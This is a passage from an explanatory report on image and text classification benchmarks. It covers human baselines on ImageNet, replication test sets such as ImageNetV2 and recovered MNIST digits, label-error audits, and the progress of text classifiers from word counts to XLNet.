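| Either annotator correct | 2.4% | 2017 (2.25%) |

Machines took one year to go from matching the best untrained person to matching Karpathy, but six to go from matching the weakest to matching the pair of annotators. The choice of people therefore matters far more than the sampling error in Karpathy's score, which makes little difference because machines passed both ends of his interval during 2015. One of the five untrained people did slightly better than the annotator who had practised, although they labelled different images, so "untrained" and "trained" are not clearly separate levels on this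 test.

Halvings of the error rate measure the width of the range of human performance without relying on contest dates. The error rates of the median untrained person and Karpathy are 1.9 halvings apart, and those of the weakest person and the pair are 3.4 apart. From 2012 to 2015, the winning error halved every 1.4 years. At that pace, those distances would take 2.7 and 4.8 years. Three years is therefore a reasonable estimate for the range AI Impacts chose, but a forecaster shouldn't treat it as a fixed property of image recognition.

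### Five trained people and several right answers

All these scores use top-5 error, which can be too lenient. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a system that recognises a turtle can name all five and be marked correct. Top-1 error is too strict when a picture shows several objects. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) used what they called multi-label accuracy, which gives each system or person a single guess but accepts any label that correctly describes something in the picture.

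To decide which labels to accept, three of the researchers reviewed every first guess by 72 published networks on about 40,000 images, a total of 182,597 different answers. Of the images from the original validation set, 18.2% had more than one correct label.

Five of the researchers then trained for the test. They practised on 3,000 other images and did extra drills on groups such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays, with immediate feedback on their answers. They also consulted a dog-show judge and wrote a 400-page guide to the classes. During the test they could look at this guide and at 100 example photographs per class, while Karpathy had 13 per class. Each labelled 2,000 images, half from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had collected using the original procedure. The median person spent 36 hours on the task.

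| Person or network | Original images | New images | Original images, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Residual network, 50 layers | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% |
| EfficientNet-B8 | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| ResNeXt, pretrained on Instagram photographs | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% |

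On the original images, the best network outscored two of the five people and trailed the other three, one of them by only two images. It trailed person E by 18 images. A paired test gives a p-value of 0.037 for that gap, which somewhat overstates the evidence because E was the best of the five. Shankar and colleagues conclude that only the latest networks of 2020 matched their best labeller. They put all five people 3 to 9 points ahead of the networks of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared.

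People did better still on the 590 classes of objects, where the best person beat the best network by about four points. All five people failed on the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks failed on the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, such as a cup or a nail. Russakovsky and colleagues had found the same pattern six years earlier, although networks had improved a great deal since then.

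Between the original test and the new images, no person's accuracy changed by more than a point, while the three networks in the table lost between 5 and 8 points. On the new images, four of the five people beat the best network by at least four points, and the fifth, person A, beat it by 1.5. Part of the networks' apparent skill on the original test thus depended on details of how its images had been collected.

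The experiment favoured people in some ways. The five were authors of the paper, and they reviewed which answers to accept, using distinctions they had worked out together. During the final review, they mixed in answers from networks and hid each person's own answers. However, the networks had learned from ImageNet's original labels and had no access to the guide. Persons A, B and C had also seen the test images while preparing the labels, but they did not look at the images for six months before training, and persons D and E, who had never seen them, did about as well.

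Changing the rules and training people more thoroughly therefore moves the crossing point from 2015 to about 2020. It would also lengthen AI Impacts' three-year interval to about eight years, if the date for matching untrained people stayed at 2012. The eight-year figure is only indicative, because none of these studies gave untrained people the multi-label test.

By 2022, machines had caught up on this measure too. The best networks scored about 97% on multi-label ImageNet, close to person E's 97.3%. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), which used Shankar and colleagues' labelling method, examined the remaining mistakes. Expert reviewers judged nearly half of them to be correct, but considered about 40% obviously wrong.

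### GPT-4o and human annotators in 2026

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared people's labels with the answers of GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts text and images. Trained annotators relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, which left out most wild animals. GPT-4o's answers matched the new labels on 82.4% of the images, compared with 90.0% for the best specialised network.

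The researchers then returned to 2,972 difficult images for which the annotators had rejected ImageNet's original label. GPT-4o's answer differed from the annotators' new label on about half of these. In a second round, annotators saw four suggestions for each image, in random order and without their sources: GPT-4o's answer, the first-round label, the original label and another model's answer. In about half of the cases where GPT-4o's answer and the first-round label had differed, they accepted GPT-4o's answer, either in place of the first-round label or in addition to it.

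This shows how much a measured score can depend on the annotators. On the difficult images with a single first-round label, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34% to 55% after the second round, even though its answers had not changed. These results don't show that GPT-4o classifies images better than people do, because the disputed images made up only about 5% of the total, and accepting a good suggestion is easier than thinking of the label oneself.

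## New test sets that checked the old scores

For about a decade, researchers used the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 50,000 ImageNet validation images both to report scores and to choose between designs. Some of the fall in error may therefore have come from choosing designs that happened to suit those images. To find out, several groups tested existing systems on images that no developer had seen, and others rechecked the labels.

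### How repeated use can inflate a score

A developer can overfit a test set without ever training on it. Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random on a two-class test with 10,000 examples. The developer keeps the roughly 500 programs that scored above 50% and takes their majority vote on each example. The vote will get about 57% of the test right, which is 14 standard errors above chance. On new examples it will score about 50%, because the programs are only guessing. The developer saw only total scores, but each one revealed a little about the test labels.

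If choosing designs by their test scores had inflated the records, the newest systems' scores should drop the most on new images, because those systems build on the most rounds of such choices.

### CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

In 2018 Recht and colleagues built a second CIFAR-10 test set, CIFAR-10.1, from the same collection of tiny images as the original. Each image in that collection is labeled with the search keyword used to find it, such as "stealth bomber", the most common keyword among CIFAR-10's airplanes. Because the mix of keywords affects the difficulty, the team took the 25 most common keywords for each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and kept them in the original proportions. One researcher followed the original instructions to pick about 9,000 candidates, and a second checked them. The final set had about 2,000 images. The team ran no classifiers until the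 set was finished, so existing systems could not influence the selection.

All 30 systems did worse on the new images. The accuracy of widely used networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and adjusting their training settings recovered only about 0.6 percentage points.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) added newer CIFAR-10 systems and built a new test set for ImageNet. They collected photographs from Flickr with upload dates similar to those of the original images. As with the original ImageNet, Mechanical Turk workers marked the candidates that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency. The team then chose ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original validation images. They tested more than 60 systems on the resulting set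 of 10,000 images, called ImageNetV2.

| Benchmark | System | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, new images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, simple classifier | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual network, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pyramidal network, automated augmentation | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
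| ImageNet | Hand-designed features | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Residual network, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet, layout found by automated search | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The ranking of the systems hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new scores well from the old ones:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

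ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On CIFAR-10, a system with 90% accuracy on the old images would get about 79% on the new ones, and a system with 95% would get about 88%. A five-point gain on the old images therefore corresponded to a gain of more than eight points on the new ones.

### Why the pattern suggests harder images

Random variation in which new images were selected can't explain the drops, because the 95% confidence interval for a score on 10,000 images is at most one point either way. Both lines have slopes above 1, whereas overfitting would have made them flatter, with later gains shrinking or vanishing on the new images. Recht and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting, since reusing the original test set could have inflated every system's score on it by roughly the same number of points.

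They also offer a simple model of how harder images would produce such lines. Each system has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A system's chance of getting an image of difficulty τ right is Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Averaging over all the images gives

accuracy = Φ( (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

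Harder images have a higher μ, which moves every system the same distance down the curve. A shift of half a unit lowers one system's accuracy from 84% to 69%, but lowers a better system's accuracy only from 97.7% to 93.3%, because the curve is flatter near the top.

The published scores fit this description closely. The seven CIFAR-10 systems that Recht and colleagues highlight all moved by 0.42 to 0.47 units, whether they started at 85.6% or 98.4%. The steep CIFAR-10 line therefore seems to come mainly from the ceiling on accuracy, and is weak evidence that newer networks handle unfamiliar images better. On ImageNet, the eight highlighted systems moved by 0.31 to 0.36 units. Newer networks moved slightly further than AlexNet, which could reflect a little overfitting, but the difference is not much larger than the sampling error.

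Progress still looks slower on the new images when measured by how long the error takes to halve. Between the early convolutional network and the best system in the table, the CIFAR-10 error fell by a factor of 7.2 on the old images and 5.0 on the new ones. Between AlexNet and PNASNet, the ImageNet error fell by a factor of 2.5 on the old images and 2.0 on the new ones. Halving times based on the new images would be about a quarter longer for CIFAR-10 and a third longer for ImageNet.

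Recht and colleagues also showed how easily the difficulty of a test set can change. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidate Flickr images and checked all three sets by hand for wrong labels.

| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers marked the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
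| Images that workers marked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed scores by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the lowest and highest scores among the convolutional networks that followed AlexNet.

### Noisy votes and the ImageNet drop

The matched images were harder than the originals, although the matching should have made them equally easy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why with an analogy. Suppose someone has a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and wants to find matching coins in a pile of fair ones. They flip each fair coin ten times and pick those that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. The chosen coins match the rigged ones on those ten flips, but further flips would show that they are fair.

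The same thing can happen with votes from ten workers. ImageNet's photographs had already passed one round of selection, while the Flickr candidates included both clear and unclear pictures, so a Flickr photograph's high selection frequency was more likely to be partly luck. In a simplified version of Engstrom and colleagues' model, with illustrative values for the quality of the candidates, ten votes per image produce a set whose selection frequencies are a blend of 71% ImageNet-like images and 29% unfiltered ones.

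The researchers then collected 40 new votes per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas ImageNetV2's average had been slightly higher in the first round of votes. Adjusting for the new frequencies reduced the average accuracy gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Even 40 votes leave some noise, and two methods of correcting for it gave smaller gaps of 4.6 and 3.6 points, the latter with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

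Engstrom and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the matching on the original votes, using five per image instead of ten. The accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisy votes cause the problem. Their correction treats all workers as equally strict, and allowing for differences between workers might explain more of the gap.

Overfitting therefore accounts for at most a few points of the ImageNet drop, and any other differences between the two sets may explain some of those points. The correction also lowered the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09. Gains on the old images seem to have carried over in full to the new images, but there is no longer good evidence that the gains were larger there.

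### The recovered MNIST digits

MNIST allowed a cleaner test because its creators had prepared 60,000 test digits and released only 10,000. The other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) recreated them from the original NIST scans by working out how the creators had cropped, shrunk and centred each digit. They adjusted their program until its versions of the training digits matched the published ones almost pixel for pixel. The released and lost digits came from the same pool, so the two groups should be about equally hard.

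| Method | Error on the 10,000 official digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| Residual network, 18 layers | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG network, 11 layers | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Committee of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every method did slightly worse on the recovered digits, but the ranking barely changed and the best system remained the best. Some of the difference may be because the official digits are a slightly easy sample, since the nearest-neighbour classifier's error also rose, by 0.24 points, even though it has little to tune. Keysers's concern that groups had tuned their systems on the test images was reasonable, but the effect was at most a few tenths of a point.

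Yadav and Bottou also explain why rankings stay reliable longer than scores when a test set is reused. Suppose one classifier misses 200 of 10,000 digits and another misses 170, with 40 digits that only the first misses and 10 that only the second misses. Researchers could make 4,545 such comparisons and still conclude at the 95% level that the second is better. But after only 50 experiments, the first classifier's error rate is uncertain by half a percentage point, which is more than the 0.3-point gap between the two. The calculation assumes researchers plan the comparisons in advance, which they rarely do, so the real limits are lower.

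### How many labels are wrong

A new test set doesn't correct wrong labels in the old one. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten datasets for wrong labels. For each dataset, a program compared the labels with a trained model's predictions and flagged the most suspicious labels. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged example, and the researchers counted the label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

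| Test set | Labels counted as errors | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet validation images | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| IMDB film reviews | 725 | 2.90% |

These counts show that the best scores had come close to the ceiling. The MNIST committee that made only nine mistakes must have matched at least six of the 15 doubtful labels. On CIFAR-10, the record error of 0.5% from 2020 is below the share of doubtful labels, which helps explain why scores have hardly improved since.

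The figures are minimums, because workers checked only what the program had flagged. Experts therefore reviewed a sample of ImageNet images more carefully, spending 67 seconds on each label instead of five. They found problems in 16% of the images that the program had not flagged, which raises the estimate for ImageNet to about 20%. In more than half of those cases, the recorded label was right but another label also fit. If such cases are not counted as errors, the experts' results imply that about 9% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong.

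The newest full audit had similar results. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to draw a box around every immediately noticeable object in the 50,000 validation images, with suggestions from AI models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed nothing from any of the thousand classes. A third of the images showed more than one class. Earlier studies put that share between 11% and 22%. The estimates differ partly because some annotators look harder for small objects than others. The seven annotators were not wildlife experts, so some of their animal labels may also be wrong.

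Some errors make a perfect score impossible. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes groups of duplicate images in the training and validation sets where each copy has a different label. Harder benchmarks can have even more label errors, because selecting images that AI systems get wrong also selects mislabelled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 difficult images, half of which come from ImageNet.

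### Scores and rankings on corrected labels

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the progress on ImageNet remained after relabelling. They collected candidate labels from six networks and asked five people about each candidate, except on images where all the networks agreed with the original label. Any accepted label counted as correct, as in Shankar and colleagues' multi-label accuracy.

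| System | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| Residual network, 50 layers | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| ResNeXt, pretrained on Instagram photographs | 85.4% | 89.1% |
| BiT-L | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-L2, trained with Noisy Student | 88.4% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet's original labels | 100% | 90.0% |

For the less accurate half of the systems, accuracy on the new labels rose about 0.86 points for each point gained on the original labels, compared with only 0.51 points for the more accurate half. By the end of 2019, two networks agreed with the new labels slightly more often than ImageNet's original labels did.

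Some of the later gains came from predicting which of several correct answers ImageNet had recorded. More than three quarters of the pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A system that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the recorded one about 30% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time. Tests on new images can miss this kind of overfitting if the images were labelled the same way.

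Volkov and colleagues' figures show that wrong labels account for at least a third of the mistakes counted against EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten systems they tested. Excluding images without a valid class, EVA-02 made about 4,170 mistakes by the original labels. The new labels show that in about 1,400 of these cases, EVA-02 was right and the original label was wrong. The true share of mistakes caused by labeling is higher, because EVA-02 also lost credit on some pictures with several correct labels. For GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that made three times as many mistakes, the share is at least 14%.

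EVA-02's accuracy rose by only 0.05 points on the new labels. It must have lost almost as many correct answers as it gained, so at least 1,370 of its answers had originally been marked correct because they matched a wrong label. GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points, probably because its training depended less on ImageNet's labels.

Relabelling changed rankings mainly where scores were close. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the order of 34 ImageNet networks largely unchanged. In Volkov and colleagues' comparison of ten systems, the top two and bottom three kept their places, while the five in between changed order.

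Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 networks on the mislabelled images alone. NASNet came first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while an 18-layer residual network went from last to first. If the share of such images rose from 2.9% to 9%, the 18-layer network would beat the 50-layer one overall. The way the researchers found these images probably exaggerates the effect, because they flagged images using a 50-layer residual network, and the main correction that workers could choose was its prediction. This favours similar networks. Volkov and colleagues' annotators labelled every image. On the single-object images with wrong labels, the four systems trained on ImageNet's labels all scored between 35.6% and 36.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 46%.

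### Unusual views and different images

ImageNetV2 and the relabelled images are still the kind of photographs people post online. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on objects in unusual positions. Workers photographed household objects in their own homes, following randomly assigned instructions for the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. The 50,000 images cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113 classes, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores remained large.

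Part of the gap came from cluttered scenes. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, found that accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points when networks were given only the part of the picture containing the object. That would still leave a gap of at least 15 points, so the unusual views probably made the objects themselves harder to recognise.

Later systems do better on ObjectNet. To look for label errors, Volkov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a network trained on images and text, on 18,574 ObjectNet images. The two systems gave the same answer for 11,916 images, and that answer matched ObjectNet's label for 91% of these. Each system therefore got at least 58% of all the images right, compared with roughly 40% for the best network in the 2019 study. Their true scores are higher, since this minimum leaves out images that only one system got right, and the researchers estimate that at least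 436 labels are wrong.

Networks trained on ImageNet can also do significantly worse on ordinary web pictures of the same classes. Shirali and Hardt showed this in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* by building a version of ImageNet from LAION, a large collection of web images, which they searched by caption. They attribute the difference to ImageNet's workers, who chose pictures by looking at them and so favoured stereotypical examples.

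All these tests used networks already trained on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether the designs themselves would be as useful on other data. They built a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible except in scale and number of classes, and trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each one improved on earlier designs by a similar amount. The comparison covered six designs, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). These can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The result is evidence that the large gains on ImageNet carry over to other data, but six designs are too few to show whether leads of half a point do.

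## Text classification from film reviews to encyclopedia topics

In the 2010s, the best-known text benchmarks had far fewer classes than ImageNet, usually between two and 20. Their error rates fell too, but neural networks took longer to overtake older methods. Three years after AlexNet, classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases were still more accurate than neural networks on several benchmarks.

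### Film reviews with two labels

*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the IMDb benchmark, in which models classify film reviews as positive or negative. The dataset, *IMDB Movie Reviews* (Maas and colleagues, 2011), has 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, plus unlabelled ones. The labelled reviews are all strongly positive or strongly negative, which makes them easier to classify than an unfiltered set of reviews.

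Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) point out in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* that counting words works well on long texts because a few strong words, such as "awesome", often reveal the writer's opinion. In the mid-2010s, Zhao reported in *Learning Document Embeddings by Predicting N-grams for Sentiment Classification* that counts of short word sequences were still the state of the art for long film reviews and outperformed networks that turned a whole document into a list of numbers.

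The error rates in the table come from Howard and Ruder's *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018) and Yang, Dai and colleagues' *XLNet* (2019). Several of the methods use an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary.

| Year | Method | IMDb error | Test reviews wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | LSTM pretrained on similar texts | 7.64% | 1,910 |
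| 2016 | Two methods with equal scores | 5.9% | about 1,480 |
| 2018 | ULMFiT, pretrained on Wikipedia | 4.6% | about 1,150 |
| 2018 | LSTM trained on labelled and unlabelled texts | 4.32% | 1,080 |
| 2019 | BERT | 4.51% | about 1,130 |
| 2019 | XLNet | 3.20% | 800 |

The numbers of reviews that BERT and ULMFiT misclassified differ by fewer than 20, well within the sampling error, and both models made more mistakes than the LSTM trained on labelled and unlabelled texts. XLNet made 280 fewer mistakes than that LSTM, a difference of more than six standard errors.

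XLNet's score is also close to the ceiling. It made 800 mistakes on the test set, where Northcutt and colleagues counted 725 of the labels as errors.

### Single sentences

A single sentence gives a system fewer clues than a long review, and word counts don't show which words a "not" applies to. According to Socher and colleagues, accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative had not passed 80% for several years.

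The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is built from 10,662 film review excerpts from the website Rotten Tomatoes. A program split them into 11,855 sentences and divided those into 215,154 nested phrases. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The benchmark has a two-class version (negative and positive) and a five-class version that adds very negative, neutral and very positive.

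Socher and colleagues' network represents each word as a list of numbers and combines these lists phrase by phrase. For "not very good", it first combines "very" with "good", and then adds "not". If *x* is the list formed by joining the numbers for two parts, the numbers for the whole phrase are

*p* = *f*( *x*ᵀ*Vx* + *Wx* ),

where *V* and *W* are learned weights and *f* keeps each result between −1 and 1. The second term adds up the contributions of the two parts. The first multiplies them together, so "not" can reverse the meaning of what follows instead of just making it slightly more negative.

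This network raised two-class accuracy from 80% to 85.4%. Part of the gain came from the phrase labels, since every method Socher and colleagues tried improved when trained on them. The online list *Stanford Sentiment Treebank 5 results collected* gives 82.4% and 82.9% for two of the group's older networks.

On the five-class version, the network scored 80.7%, 9.7 points higher than methods based on word counts. That score is an average over phrases of all lengths, and most short phrases are neutral. It can't be compared with five-class scores on whole sentences, which are harder to rate.

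Two-class accuracy reached 88.1% in 2014 with a convolutional network. Scores for 2017 papers in the community list *Sentiment analysis* range from 89.5% to 93.2%. One of those networks, which scored 91.8%, had first learned to generate reviews. By October 2019, a group of XLNet networks had reached 97.1% on the leaderboard of GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes this one. The error had fallen from 14.6% to 2.9% in six years.

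### Word counts against neural networks in 2015

Most public text datasets were too small for the large networks that had succeeded on images, so Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built eight larger ones in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. They mostly used existing labels, such as the stars customers gave with their reviews or the website section where a news story appeared. Within each of the eight datasets, every class has the same number of examples.

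The researchers' own network processed text as a sequence of characters, with no prior information about where words begin or what they mean. It took in up to 1,014 characters from a set of 70 letters, digits and symbols, and its first filters covered seven characters at a time. The researchers compared versions of this network with word-based networks and with simple classifiers based on counts.

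The classifiers used counts of either the 50,000 most common words or the 500,000 most common sequences of up to five words. In some versions, rare words got more weight:

weight = count × ln( *N* / *N*(word) ),

where *N* is the number of training texts and *N*(word) is the number that contain the word. A word found in half of all texts gets a weight of 0.7 each time it occurs, and one found in a thousandth of them gets 6.9.

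| Dataset | Classes | Training texts | Best error, counts | Best error, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topics | 4 | 120,000 | 7.64% | 8.55% |
| Sogou News, topics | 5 | 450,000 | 2.81% | 4.39% |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia topics | 14 | 560,000 | 1.31% | 1.37% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 560,000 | 4.36% | 4.60% |
| Yelp reviews, stars | 5 | 650,000 | 40.14% | 37.95% |
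| Yahoo Answers, topics | 10 | 1,400,000 | 28.96% | 28.80% |
| Amazon reviews, stars | 5 | 3,000,000 | 44.74% | 40.43% |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 3,600,000 | 7.98% | 4.93% |

Methods that count words and phrases scored best on the four smallest datasets. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these methods remained a strong choice for up to several hundred thousand texts, and that their character-level networks did better only with several million.

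Dataset size can't fully explain the results, because the type of task also varies. The neural networks clearly won at predicting star ratings on Yelp's 650,000 texts, but their lead at sorting Yahoo Answers by topic was smaller than the sampling error, even though that dataset has more than twice as many texts. All three of their clear wins were on reviews, where word order matters more than for topics. The comparison also slightly favours the networks, because the table compares the best of up to 17 networks with the best of only four counting methods.

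Data augmentation, which had helped so much on CIFAR-10, was less useful for text. Unlike shifting an image, reordering the words in a sentence can change its meaning, so Zhang and colleagues replaced random words with synonyms from a thesaurus. For their larger character-level network, this lowered the error on Amazon's two-class reviews from 5.51% to 4.93% but raised it on AG News from 12.82% to 13.39%.

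### How ULMFiT learned from unlabelled text

By 2018, developers of image systems usually started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The network's early layers already detected shapes and textures useful for many tasks. Developers of text systems usually reused only a pretrained first layer, a table that represents each word as a list of numbers, and trained the rest of the network on the task's labelled examples.

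Howard and Ruder wanted to reuse a whole network. Their method, ULMFiT, starts with a language model, a network trained to predict the next word. To do this well, the network must learn about grammar, which words belong together, and even sentiment. It can be trained on any text, with or without labels.

Others had tried this before. The LSTM of 2015 in the IMDb table was also a fine-tuned language model, but it overfitted when it had only 10,000 labelled examples, and it needed millions of documents similar to the task's own. Howard and Ruder argued that the idea was sound and that developers had lacked a good way to carry it out. The main danger was that a network would forget what it had learned earlier as soon as it trained on a new task. ULMFiT works in three steps:

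1. A three-layer LSTM learns to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, which contain 103 million words. Developers need to do this only once.
2. The same network continues predicting words, but now in the task's own texts, such as film reviews. Each layer changes 2.6 times more slowly than the one above it, because the lower layers hold more general knowledge. The size of the adjustments rises quickly during the first tenth of training and then shrinks slowly.
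3. Two new layers on top of the network learn to predict the label. At first only the last layer of the network may change. The program then releases one more layer after each pass through the data, until the whole network is training.

The new top layers receive the network's final summary of the text, along with the average and maximum of its signals over the whole text, so that a decisive phrase early in a long review isn't lost. Howard and Ruder also trained a second network to process text backwards and averaged the two networks' predictions, which reduced the IMDb error from 5.30% to 4.58%.

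Tests on held-out training examples, using only the forward network, show how much each source of text contributed. TREC-6 is a small dataset of questions sorted into six types.

| Text used for predicting words | IMDb error | AG News error | TREC-6 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, classifier trained from scratch | 9.93% | 6.81% | 13.36% |
| Wikipedia only | 6.99% | 6.09% | 6.38% |
| The task's own texts only | 5.63% | 5.52% | 10.67% |
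| Both | 5.00% | 5.38% | 5.69% |

On IMDb and AG News, most of the gain came from training the model to predict words in the task's own texts, and pretraining on Wikipedia added little. This pretraining helped far more on TREC-6, where the task's own text was only 5,500 short training questions.

ULMFiT also reduced the need for labels. With 100 labelled IMDb reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 10 times as many. Adding 50,000 unlabelled reviews to its training raised that factor to 100. On AG News, the corresponding factors were 20 and 50.

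Pretraining on text had one advantage over pretraining on ImageNet, which was that usable text was almost unlimited. Howard and Ruder used only a small part of it and expected larger and more varied collections to improve the results.

### News and encyclopedia topics up to XLNet

AG News contains the titles and short descriptions of news articles from the four largest classes in a bigger collection. DBpedia contains the titles and abstracts of Wikipedia articles in 14 non-overlapping classes.

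| Year | Method | AG News error | DBpedia error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Weighted counts of word sequences | 7.64% | 1.31% |
| 2016 | Convolutional network | 6.57% | 0.84% |
| 2018 | ULMFiT | 5.01% | 0.80% |
| 2018 | LSTM trained on labelled and unlabelled texts | 4.95% | 0.70% |
| 2019 | BERT | – | 0.64% |
| 2019 | XLNet | 4.45% | 0.60% |

Convolutional networks overtook count-based methods within a year, even on AG News with its 120,000 training texts. The limit Zhang and colleagues observed was therefore specific to the networks of 2015. A deeper convolutional network in 2017 did slightly worse than the 2016 one on both datasets, with error rates of 6.87% and 0.88%.

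The two test sets differ greatly in size, which affects whether the later gains exceed sampling error. AG News has only 7,600 test articles, so XLNet's lead of 0.56 points over ULMFiT amounts to 43 articles, or about 1.6 standard errors. On DBpedia, which has 70,000 test articles, ULMFiT's gain of 0.04 points over the convolutional network is still within sampling error, but XLNet's gain of 0.20 points over ULMFiT, or 140 articles, is not.

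XLNet changed how a network learns from unlabelled text. ULMFiT's language model predicts a word from the words on one side of it, while BERT uses the words on both sides. BERT's training program hides about 15% of the words, and BERT predicts each hidden word separately. If "New" and "York" are both hidden in "New York is a city", BERT can't use one to predict the other. XLNet predicts words in random order and can use those it has already predicted. It learns to use context from both sides by training on many different orders.

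XLNet's full training set was also much larger than BERT's, with about 33 billion words and word fragments compared with about 4 billion from books and Wikipedia articles. Training took five and a half days on 512 of Google's specialised chips.

To test the new way of predicting words separately from the effect of more text and longer training, XLNet's developers first trained it on BERT's data with almost the same settings. Its error on the two-class treebank was 5.6%, compared with 6.0% for the best of three versions of BERT. With the full data and longer training, XLNet's error fell to 3.0%. RoBERTa, a version of BERT that other researchers had trained on more text, reached 3.6%. More text and longer training therefore seem to have mattered much more on this task than the new way of predicting words.

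Pretraining also helped when labelled data was plentiful. On Amazon's two-class dataset, which has 3.6 million labelled reviews, the pretrained model XLNet lowered the error to 2.11%, from 3.32% for a convolutional network from 2017.

### More classes and finer distinctions

XLNet's error rate on DBpedia was one-seventh of its error rate on AG News, even though DBpedia has more than three times as many classes. An article about a company is easy to tell from one about a plant, while a news story about a technology company's profits could count as either business or technology. DBpedia also has more training examples for each class.

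The Yelp and Amazon review datasets show the effect of finer distinctions more directly, because each has a two-class and a five-class version.

| Reviews | XLNet's error, two classes | XLNet's error, five classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1.37% | 27.05% | 20 |
| Amazon | 2.11% | 31.67% | 15 |

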